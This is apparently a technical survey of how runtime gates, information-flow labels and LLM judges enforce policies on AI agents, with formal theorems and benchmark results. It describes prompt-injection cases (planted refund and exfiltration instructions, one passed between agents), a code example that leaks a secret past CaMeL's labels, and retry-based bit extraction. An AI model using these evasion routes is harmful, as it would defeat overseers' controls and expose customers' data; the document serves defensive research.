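Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, so whether a run satisfies the policy cannot depend on other runs. The monitor must also reject a partial run that breaks the policy, even if a later step would repair it, because the program might stop before that step. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that can be enforced under these constraints is a safety property.

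Some familiar security goals fail the first condition. Suppose the shop wants the assistant's emails not to depend on a customer's health record. To check this, the monitor would have to compare the current run with others in which the record was different, but it has access only to the current run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as one of Schneider's examples, which forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. This rule stops the leak but also blocks harmless messages, so the monitor is no longer transparent for the shop's original goal.

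Not every safety property is enforceable either. For example, the rule that every refund request gets an answer within an hour is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation, because it cannot stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Under its definition, a policy is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failed login by watching the clock and blocking any login attempted too soon. A requirement to deliver within three time units of a request is not enforceable, because the violation happens at a tick of the clock.

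### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor is called an edit automaton. It withholds each action while letting the program continue as if the action had succeeded, then releases the whole sequence once that sequence obeys the policy.

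To enforce the rule that every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email, an edit automaton would hold the refund, report to the assistant that the payment went through, and wait. When the assistant sends the confirmation, the automaton releases the refund and the email together. If the assistant never sends one, the refund is never issued. Every run visible from outside therefore complies with the rule, although the rule is not a safety property.

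Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every renewal property that an algorithm can check on finite runs and that permits doing nothing. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is the confirmation rule if one email can confirm all earlier refunds. If each refund needs its own email, the rule is no longer a renewal property. For example, the assistant could run forever, paying refund 1, paying refund 2, confirming 1, paying 3, confirming 2, and so on. Every refund is eventually confirmed, but after the start at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release the actions it holds. Ligatti and colleagues make the same argument about programs that open and close files or other resources.

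Holding back an action also requires the monitor to simulate its result for the assistant in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then cancel the email. A refund may raise the same problem, since the assistant may need a transaction number that only the payment system can issue. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) therefore sorts actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. It classes sending an email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. Holding an action and releasing it later requires both abilities, so if no action in a system allows both, this strategy adds nothing to what a monitor can enforce.

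### A gate whose decisions are final

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* starts from this last situation, in which a call is final once the gate allows it, and proves that no such gate can enforce the confirmation rule. If the gate blocks a proposed refund, it isn't transparent, because it has interfered with a run in which the confirmation email would have followed. If it allows the refund, it isn't sound, because the assistant may never send the email. Substituting some other action would also interfere with the compliant run, and if the gate substitutes an equivalent refund, the assistant might still never send the email.

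The shop can still get most of what it wants by changing the rule or the tool. The payment system could hold each refund as pending, and the gate could allow the money to be released only if a confirmation is already in the mail queue. The gate would then be checking something that has already happened before it allows the irreversible step.

Ray models an action as a name with data attached, such as refund(17, 60, today). Customer numbers and amounts have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible actions, and a policy can't list all the permitted ones. Ray instead expresses the policy as a register automaton, a machine with finitely many control states and a fixed number of registers, each of which can store one data value and compare it with another. Ray adds a counter, starting at zero, for every key, which can be a customer or a pair of customer and day. The machine reads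 the actions one by one, and each action moves it to a new state or updates its memory. Some moves lead to a bad state that the machine can never leave. The machine can also use a fixed list of external yes-or-no predicates, such as "this message contains private data".

For R2, let s(k, w) be the amount that customer k has received on day w, and set the cap at 100 euros for this example. A refund of v euros leads to the bad state if s(k, w) + v > 100. Otherwise the machine adds v to the counter. A gate that runs this machine produces the following decisions on one day:

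| Proposed refund | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to customer 17 | 0 | 60 | allow |
| 30 to customer 17 | 60 | 90 | allow |
| 20 to customer 17 | 90 | 110 | block |
| 20 to customer 18 | 0 | 20 | allow |
| 10 to customer 17 | 90 | 100 | allow |

The blocked refund leaves the counter at 90, because the model counts only actions that took effect. The assistant can continue afterwards, whereas Schneider's monitor would have terminated it at the third row. The gate could also have replaced the 20-euro refund with a 10-euro one.

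### The theorem and its proof

Call a finite trace a good prefix if it contains no bad prefix, so that some continuation would still obey the policy. Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that the outside predicates always have their true values. For any policy that permits at least one run, it then states:

A deterministic gate of this kind can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton of this kind recognises its good prefixes.

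The restriction to policies that permit something is necessary. Ligatti and colleagues had already found that no monitor can enforce a policy that forbids everything, including doing nothing. Such a policy is a safety property, but it leaves the monitor with nothing valid to output.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate from an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would lead to the bad state. The gate is sound because the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix. A compliant run never leads to the bad state, so the gate never interferes with one.

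The other direction shows that if a gate is sound and transparent, its policy must be a safety property. Suppose the policy is not one, as with the confirmation rule. Then some run x breaks the policy even though every finite prefix of x has a compliant continuation. For the confirmation rule, x could be a refund followed by an endless series of record lookups. If the actions of x are proposed to the gate one at a time, then at each step the gate has the same history and the same proposal as in some compliant run that begins like x (in the example, one that sends the confirmation later). A transparent gate must allow the action in that compliant run, and a deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same input, so the gate allows every step of x. The run that takes effect therefore breaks the policy, which contradicts soundness.

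Ray's written proof has a gap at this point. Ray defines soundness as never letting a bad prefix take effect, but x has no bad prefix, since each finite part of it could still be extended to a run that obeys the policy. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would be sound for the confirmation rule, which contradicts Ray's result about that rule. The argument works if soundness requires the whole run to obey the policy, even when the run is infinite, as in Ligatti and colleagues' definition. The two definitions agree on infinite runs for safety properties, so this change leaves the construction intact.

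We still need an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, and the gate can serve as one. The automaton runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate blocks or changes an action. Every good prefix has a compliant continuation, so transparency guarantees that the gate allows every action in the prefix. Any other trace has a first action that completes a bad prefix, and soundness guarantees that the gate stops that action.

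Ray also considers gates with more freedom. A gate that can run any algorithm can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and some algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix. Letting a gate substitute actions does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, because a transparent gate may replace only proposals that already break the policy. Substitution can give a better result than a refusal, as when the customer gets 10 euros instead of nothing. A gate that makes random choices can also enforce only safety properties if it must be sound and transparent with probability one.

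### Checking the policy itself

A gate can enforce a policy correctly without detecting mistakes in it. Suppose an employee writes a rule that blocks a refund when the day's total is above 100 and below 50. No total can meet both conditions, so a gate enforcing this rule will never block a refund. A policy checker should at least detect a rule that can never fire, which requires deciding whether any sequence of actions leads the automaton to its bad state.

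Ray proves that if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it ever forbids anything. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are programs with two such counters. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or checks whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. No algorithm can decide for every Minsky machine whether it eventually halts. Ray turns any such machine into a policy by making each instruction a control state, letting each agent action execute one instruction, and declaring the halt instruction the bad state. The policy then forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide this for every policy would also solve the halting problem. A gate could still enforce the policy easily, because it only has to execute one instruction per action.

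The problem becomes decidable if counters only rise and rules compare each counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, only with fixed numbers. Ray shows that an algorithm can then decide whether a policy ever forbids anything, using memory at most polynomial in the policy's length, which places the problem in the class PSPACE. The known algorithms for the hardest PSPACE problems can take exponential time, so a check may be slow for some policies, but it always ends with an answer.

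Two reductions make this possible. The first, which Ray calls cap saturation, deals with the infinitely many values a counter could have. R2 compares the day's total only with 100. Because refunds are never negative, a total that has passed 100 stays above it, so the checker can record every such total as 101. In whole euros, this leaves 102 possible values, from 0 to 101, without changing the result. Refund amounts can be reduced in the same way, since a refund of 5,000 euros breaks the cap just as one of 101 does. The shortcut would give wrong answers for a counter that could fall, because subtracting 60 would bring a total of 101 back under the cap but not a total of 5,000.

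Even with few values per counter, the shop has a counter for every customer and no limit on the number of customers. But R2 treats each customer separately. If a trace breaks the cap for customer 17, it still does so after all actions that concern other customers are deleted, and any single-customer trace that breaks the cap is itself a violation. The checker therefore only needs to search the possible histories of a single customer, whom Ray calls a witness. A total across all customers has no such witness, but Ray's result also allows a fixed number of shared counters, to which cap saturation applies directly.

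These proofs are on paper. Ray supplies a test program that compares the reduced search with the full one, covering caps of up to three and, for some of the checks, traces of up to five steps. Ray describes the program as a regression check rather than a machine-checked proof.

Basin and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can decide if a policy is enforceable. The problem is decidable, and PSPACE-complete, for policies that a finite automaton can describe. It is undecidable for policies described by context-free languages, which can also express nested structures such as matching brackets.

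### Designing a rule language

The designer of a language for guardrail rules therefore has to choose between expressive power and guaranteed analysis. Many rules that organisations want for agents fit within the decidable part, including identity checks before access, spending caps per recipient, rate limits, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The decidable part also covers the approvals for single objects that Kekatos and colleagues consider typical of agents' obligations, with the object as the key.

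Because the day is part of the key, a daily cap doesn't need a counter that resets at midnight. A designer can use the same method for weekly quotas or per-order limits.

Other natural rules fall outside Ray's fragment. One is that refunds to a customer must never exceed what that customer has paid. Both totals only rise, but the rule compares them, and their difference can rise and fall. Testing whether the totals are equal is the same as testing whether the difference is zero, so such comparisons can recreate the counters that make analysis undecidable. A rule that lowers each customer's cap once the shop's overall total passes some figure is also outside the fragment, because it links a customer's counter to a shared one. A gate can easily enforce both rules. The shop loses only the guarantee that a checker will always find the mistakes in them, and a checker may still succeed on a particular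 policy.

Banning such rules altogether would lose more than it gained, so a sensible language would keep a restricted core and mark the rules that go beyond it. Schneider's work supports keeping rules separate in any case. If several monitors each enforce one safety property and every action must pass them all, together they enforce every property. The counters must then change only after every monitor has allowed the action. Otherwise the refund monitor might count a 20-euro refund that the identity monitor then blocks.

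Running a gate from the restricted core takes little computation. For each call, the gate looks up one key, compares a few numbers and updates a counter. The lookup time grows only logarithmically with the number of stored keys.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Every relevant effect has to pass through the gate under a name the policy recognises. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers all the ways to send one, some of which may lie deep inside the system. For the shop's assistant, a calendar invitation or a shared document could carry private data, just as an email could. The agent must also be unable to change the gate's counters.

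A tool that runs code makes this assumption harder to satisfy. A gate that checks only the call that starts a script must determine from the script's text everything the script might do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no procedure can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones. One example program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Whether the program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which is unresolved. Running a program can reveal a violation, but the absence of one so far doesn't prove that none will follow. Limiting how long programs can run makes the question decidable, but a checker that is always right must still take almost that long on some programs. Ray's gate avoids the problem by checking one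 proposed action at a time, so the shop should send each refund that a script attempts through the gate separately.

The model also treats a blocked call as if nothing had happened, whereas real gates usually report the refusal. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor computes the state a call would lead to. If it blocks the call, it discards that state and sends the agent structured feedback so that the agent can try something else. Soundness still holds, because Ray's theorem covers every way an agent might choose its next proposal, including in response to refusals. But the refusal may have consequences that the trace omits. It takes time, it may set off a series of retries, and a message such as "this customer has reached today's limit" discloses something about the customer. The theorem also does not measure how useful the agent remains,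 which depends on what it does after a refusal.

Finally, the gate needs correct predicate values, which for R3 depend on the judge. If the judge overlooks private data in a message, the gate will apply the rule correctly but still let the message through.

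## What a proof still covers when the solver cannot read the text

No theory in an SMT solver defines "contains private data", but the programmer can declare the condition as an uninterpreted predicate, a name with no definition attached. The solver then assumes only that equal inputs get equal answers. If one email counts as private, so does an exact copy, but if the copy differs by even a comma, the solver may give it either value.

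What a proof about R3 covers therefore depends on how the modeller treats this predicate. The modeller can leave it free, take its value from a judge, or drop the rule.

### Free, judged or dropped

Suppose the shop considers a sixth guard, g6, a text classifier that blocks mail to an unapproved address whenever it flags the body. Let private(b) mean that body b really contains private data, and flagged(b) that the classifier flags it. To test g6 against R3, one asks the solver for an email that g6 lets out and R3 forbids:

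to ∉ approved ∧ ¬flagged(b) ∧ private(b)

With both predicates free, the solver finds this satisfiable. It makes private(b) true and flagged(b) false, which describes an email whose private content the classifier missed. For the allow-list, g2, the same test gives a different result:

to ∉ approved ∧ to ∈ approved ∧ private(b)

The first two parts contradict each other, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever value private(b) takes. The allow-list therefore enforces R3 under any definition of private data, including one the shop adopts later.

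The modeller can instead take the predicate's value from the classifier by adding the assumption private(b) → flagged(b), that is, that the classifier never misses. The query about g6 then becomes unsatisfiable too, but the proof holds only under that assumption. The assumption allows false alarms, which block harmless emails and so reduce transparency but do not affect soundness. Ray's theorem on gates depends on a similar assumption.

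If the shop drops R3, its proofs about identity checks and refunds stay valid, but it has no proof about private data. This choice is defensible as long as the shop also stops promising R3 to its customers.

### The price of not relying on the classifier

Give g6 a weight of 1 and add it to the shop's MaxSMT problem. The three treatments of the predicate lead to different hard formulas for R3 and different optimal sets:

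| Treatment of "private" | Hard formula for R3 | Cheapest guards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left free | g2 ∨ g3 | g1, g2, g5 | 7 |
| Taken from the classifier | g2 ∨ g3 ∨ g6 | g1, g5, g6 | 4 |
| Rule dropped | none | g1, g5 | 3 |

The difference of 3 between the first two rows is what the shop gives up by not relying on the classifier. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier misses, which someone has to measure.

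A careless encoding hides the increase from 4 to 7. Let t stand for "the classifier misses nothing", and suppose the programmer writes the hard formula as g2 ∨ g3 ∨ (g6 ∧ t), with t as an ordinary variable. The optimiser can choose the value of t, so it makes t true, which permits the set with the lower total, and returns 4. In the search for a counterexample, the solver could give a free predicate whatever value made the guard fail, but here it picks the value that helps the guard satisfy the formula. To make R3 hold either way, the programmer has to include the formula twice, once with t true and once with t false. The version with t false reduces to g2 ∨ g3, and the optimum is 7 again.

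Strictly speaking, the employee in g3 is also a judge, since approving an email means reading it and deciding what it contains. An organization that distrusts all judges would replace g2 ∨ g3 with g2 alone. The optimum would stay at 7 because the optimal solution already uses the allow-list.

### Three classes of guarantee

The gates for the allow-list, the refund cap and the identity check compare addresses, amounts, customer numbers and the order of calls, so a proof about them holds whatever the emails contain, even if an attacker wrote them. Rules about who may read which data can also give guarantees that don't depend on the text. The proof still assumes that the records are accurate and that every effect passes through the gate.

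The guarantee for R3 with the classifier depends on the label being correct. The label need not come from a language model. An employee could mark a document as confidential, or a database designer could mark a whole column as medical. The proof is the same in each case, and only the chance that the label is right differs.

A proof gives no guarantee for other rules. If the assistant tells customer 17 that the kettle has a ten-year warranty, a gate on tool calls does nothing, because no tool call took place. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives examples of agent policy rules that symbolic checks cannot enforce: a medical assistant must keep a neutral tone, and an airline assistant must not give information that came from neither the user nor the tools. Free text inside a permitted argument also goes unchecked. The allow-list will pass an email that contains a false promise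 if the address is approved.

Rewriting a rule can move it into a stronger class. One airline rule forbids the assistant to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and it takes judgment to decide what counts as asking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* suggests blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" will have to reply again with the exact word. For the final reply, a developer can replace the model's own text with a fixed cancellation summary, whose accuracy then depends on the database fields that fill it.

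### Following data from its source

R3 depends on what a text means, but a related rule depends only on where the text came from: no value derived from a customer's record goes to an unapproved address. Software can enforce this rule through information-flow control, which labels data at its source and carries the label through every later computation.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides an agent's work between two language models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension that checks plans before they run, describes the design. A privileged model receives the user's request and no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and stores the quarantined model's output in a variable.

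Say that an employee asks the assistant to send today's orders to the supplier who wrote last. The plan might be:

```
msg  = latest_message()
addr = extract(msg, "the supplier's email address")
send_email(addr, todays_orders())
```

If the message contains a planted command to refund 200 euros, no refund is made, because the plan has no refund step and the privileged model never reads the message. But the attacker can still influence the data, for example by putting a false address in the message, which the quarantined model will return. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, on the call and the labels of its arguments. Here the policy could block the email because the address came from an outside message, or because its owner is not allowed to read the orders.

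The interpreter decides this without reading the text. If the assistant wrote the email about the lady on Mill Lane from her customer record, the label stays with the text through any summary or paraphrase, and the gate blocks the email.

The origin rule still differs from R3. It also blocks "your parcel has left the warehouse" if that sentence came from the same record. If an employee types the gossip about Mill Lane into the request, the text has no customer-record label, so the rule doesn't apply. Somebody has to decide which sources get which labels, and the proof takes that decision as given.

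### Proving that the labels hold

Labels help only if the interpreter never loses one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found ways for CaMeL to lose them. With a customer's illness in place of the bank balance that they use, one of their examples works like this:

```
ill = True
tmp = True
if record.is_ill: tmp = False
if tmp: ill = False
if ill: send_email(outsider, "ill")
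```

If the customer is ill, the interpreter sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the assignment to `ill` in the fourth line. Because the interpreter labels a variable only when it runs an assignment, `ill` stays public and the last line sends the email. If the customer is well, `ill` becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider learns the secret either way.

Another leak comes from the retry loop, which lies outside CaMeL's interpreter. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, so a program that keeps retrying can extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that an untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into a string literal.

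They built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every step carries labels forward, and proved a property called noninterference: data that an observer may not see cannot affect what the observer does see. An LLM's answers are random, so the theorem concerns probabilities. Take two starting states that differ only in hidden data, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q. The totals may fall short of 1, because some runs never finish or break a policy and stop. The theorem states that there is a function ω, with a total of at most 1, such that for every q

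μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

If all runs finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω, and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the distance between them, ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if 2 percent of runs fail to finish from one state and 4 percent from the other, the distance is at most 3 percentage points.

The proof covers every program in the language, including code that the LLM writes during a run, and Garby and colleagues checked it in Lean. Noninterference is defined by comparing runs, and Schneider showed that a monitor watching a single run cannot make that comparison. LLMbda gets around this by being stricter than necessary. It stops some runs that would have leaked nothing, because the same program might have leaked if run with different hidden data.

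### What the tracking costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and then on. GPT-5.2 completed the task in 32 of 48 runs with policies off and 18 with them on, and MiMo-v2.5 did so in 34 and 18. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies on.

A survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), states that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Reruns support the claim about attacks but mostly contradict the one about performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using the small model GPT-4o-mini, also reports a completion rate of about 30 percent. Both papers propose rival defences, so their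 results call for some caution. In Nikolaou and colleagues' comparison, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Its policies blocked 26, and in the other 22 the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better model might fix those 22 plans, but it can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

Many of the blocked tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill using the payment details in a file. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, therefore lets the plan declare in advance that it will trust a particular value, which they call endorsement. With endorsement and enforcement both on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a bill-payment task where the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. To refuse that request, the agent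 would have to judge whether it looked suspicious, which it can't do from a label recording where the data came from. Without endorsement, the tracking blocks the attack, but it also blocks every legitimate bill payment of this kind. The same attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, where the developers counted it as outside the threats they meant to stop.

The low attack rates are partly due to separating the planner from untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking suite, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call, so the separation generally defeats it before any policy has to act. The labels matter for the other 47. The separation can also fail, as it did when CaMeL ran with policies off and was asked to follow the instructions in a file. Its planner wrote a loop that carried out any instruction in the file, with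 one branch for each tool, and an attacker used it.

CaMeL also reads 2.82 times as much text as an undefended agent and writes 2.73 times as much on the median AgentDojo task (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). The planner has to allow for results it hasn't received, which is harder when the agent operates a screen, because the screen could be in many different states. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to desktop tasks, the planner therefore wrote about three times as much text as all calls to the quarantined model together. A run on 17 tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with a redundant check on page structure.

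### When one agent instructs another

Such guarantees can also fail when protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats such requests as trusted. That model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

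Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that one agent can include a tool's result in a request to another, which is hard to avoid in a useful system.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data must be passed as a variable, which keeps its labels and which the receiving planner cannot read. They tested this with policies off on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks per model. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separately protected agents and never with multi-CaMeL.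 GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without protection, but this reflects the age of the attacks more than the model's safety.

On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, protecting each agent separately lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The loss would probably be larger with policies on.

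Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the shop's plan is "refund if the message reports damage, otherwise reply", a customer can get a refund by falsely reporting damage. Because the plan is fixed, the message cannot add a third option.

### When a perfect filter is possible

If labels of origin can't settle what a text means, one might hope for a filter that reads the text and never errs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when such a filter can exist. They describe a language model as a program G that turns a prompt u and a random seed r into a text G(u, r), and a policy as a set B of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the text and then blocks or passes the text. An exact guard blocks every text in B and passes every other one. Amer and colleagues assume that every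 finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed, and prove:

An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.

B is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether it belongs to B. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether any text w is in B. The algorithm runs G on one pair of prompt and seed after another until G produces w, which must happen eventually because every string is a possible output. It then gives the guard w and that prompt, and the guard's verdict determines whether w is in B.

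If B is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many texts. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a lookup table could correct those errors, and the corrected guard would decide B. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues show that a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. So is one that forbids programs that would perform a harmful action when run, which agrees with Pérez-Acle's result.

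The theorem has exceptions that matter in practice. Deployed models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and a table listing the right verdict for each would in principle be an exact guard. If the policy is undecidable, though, no single algorithm can construct that table for every maximum length. An exact guard is also possible when the policy forbids particular actions, such as calls to the refund tool, and the guard observes every action and can stop it. But if the harm lies in the text that an action delivers, such as an email body, the guard has to classify the text before allowing the action, which is the original problem.

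The theorem also doesn't put a lower limit on the average error. Suppose that a finite collection of texts accounts for 99.9 percent of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Such a guard exists for any policy, but to build it, somebody would have to know which texts in the collection are permitted.

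For R3, this missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Amer and colleagues take B as given, but nobody has given the shop the set of texts that contain private data. Suppose the shop defines private data as whatever its classifier flags. B is then decidable and the classifier is an exact guard, but the email about Mill Lane may still go out, because the shop's definition may not match what customers regard as private.

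Undecidability doesn't prevent a sound guard, since the allow-list would enforce R3 even if no algorithm could recognise private data. Amer and colleagues object that blocking harmless texts can be dangerous, because one of them may contain a warning that somebody needs. If the shop's kettles turn out to be a fire risk, the allow-list will block the recall notice to every customer whose address is not on it. The shop could exempt one fixed recall text that contains no customer data, and a gate can check for that text character by character.

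## Statistical guarantees for checks made by a language model

The proof that a text classifier enforces R3 assumes that the classifier never misses private data. With enough labelled examples, the shop can measure how often the classifier misses private data and, under some assumptions, prove an upper limit on that rate.

### Two kinds of error

A judge's miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate calls it blocks. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 calls, of which 1 percent are violations. A judge with a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent lets 5 of the 100 violations through and blocks 297 of the 9,900 legitimate calls. It also blocks the other 95 violations, so about three in four of the blocked calls are legitimate. If only one call in a thousand were a violation, 97 percent of the calls the same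 judge blocked would be legitimate.

Most judges return a score, and the gate blocks a call whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off across thresholds. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random legitimate call, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Two judges with the same AUC can still have very different false-alarm rates at the low miss rates that a shop cares about.

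### The best that a score allows

Suppose a judge gives each call one of three grades, with these invented frequencies:

| Grade | Share of violations | Share of legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 2% |
| Medium risk | 15% | 8% |
| Low risk | 5% | 90% |

A gate that blocks only high-risk calls misses 20 percent of violations and blocks 2 percent of legitimate calls. If it also blocks medium-risk calls, it misses 5 percent of violations and blocks 10 percent of legitimate calls. An operator who tolerates missing 10 percent of violations can block every high-risk call and a random two thirds of the medium-risk ones, which blocks 7.3 percent of legitimate calls.

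No rule that uses only these grades can do better. Each additional percentage point of violations caught adds 0.025 points of false alarms in the high grade, 0.53 in the medium grade and 18 in the low grade, so the gate should flag all high-grade calls before any medium-grade ones, and all medium-grade calls before any low-grade ones. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), which Ray's Theorem 2 applies to gates. Let I be the information that the gate has before the call takes effect, and let roc(β) be the lowest false-alarm rate of any rule that uses I and has a miss rate of at most β. Then roc(β) is the exact limit, provided that the gate's decisions don't affect how I is distributed. A wrapper or an ensemble that only reprocesses the same information cannot get below it.

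A gate can make better decisions with new information, such as a second judge's score or the source of an instruction. More information can't make the best possible rule worse, though the extra text may make a particular judge less accurate. Ray averaged three judges' scores and got an AUC of 0.839, against 0.814 for the best single judge, but he did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

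Suppose a guardrail blocks a call whenever either of two judges flags it. If each judge misses 5 percent of violations, the guardrail may miss between 0 and 5 percent, depending on how many violations both judges miss, so multiplying their miss rates does not reliably give the combined rate. If each judge wrongly flags 3 percent of legitimate calls, the guardrail blocks between 3 and 6 percent of them.

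### A threshold with a guarantee

The frontier describes a judge whose error rates are known exactly. In practice the shop has a limited number of examples, and conformal calibration turns them into a threshold with a proven limit on misses. Ray's version for a single decision works like this:

1. Collect n violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a target δ for the probability of a miss, and compute k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
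3. Sort the scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold. Block every call that scores at least this much.

With 199 violations and a target of 1 percent, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. Now a new violation arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all 200. The gate misses it only if it scores below the second-lowest of the others, which means that it must rank among the lowest two. The probability of that is at most 2/200, or 1 percent. In general:

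P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ

The argument holds for a judge of any quality, but a poor judge gives some violations very low scores, so the threshold ends up low and the gate blocks many harmless calls. The argument also requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration violations and the new one would be equally probable in any order.

For a 1 percent limit, the shop needs at least 99 violations, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the lowest score. With 98, k rounds down to 0, and the method certifies only the rule that blocks everything.

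The 1 percent is also an average over the calibration sets that the shop might have drawn. If none of its 99 examples falls in the lowest-scoring 1 percent of violations, the threshold is too high and the true miss rate exceeds 1 percent. This happens with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. To be 90 percent confident that its own threshold meets the limit, the shop would need 230 examples, still using the lowest score as the threshold.

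### From one call to a whole run

The guarantee weakens with each violation an agent proposes. If a run contains 20 violating proposals and the gate misses each with probability 1 percent, the probability that at least one gets through is at most 20 percent, the sum of the individual probabilities. This bound holds even if the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent. The risk is much lower in ordinary runs, where violations are rare. If each of 20 proposals independently has a 1 percent chance of being a violation, the probability that at least one violation gets through is about 0.2 percent. The higher figures apply to an agent that is under attack or keeps retrying.

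To keep the risk of missing any of 20 violations at 1 percent, the shop could calibrate each decision to a 0.05 percent risk, which takes 1,999 examples. Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole runs. This version represents each run by the lowest score among its violations, because the gate fails in that run if it misses any of them. For a 1 percent limit, 99 runs are enough, but the recorded runs must be exchangeable with future ones, which is a stronger assumption.

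### What calibration cost 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were users' tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges were given each instruction without a conversation or a tool call. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

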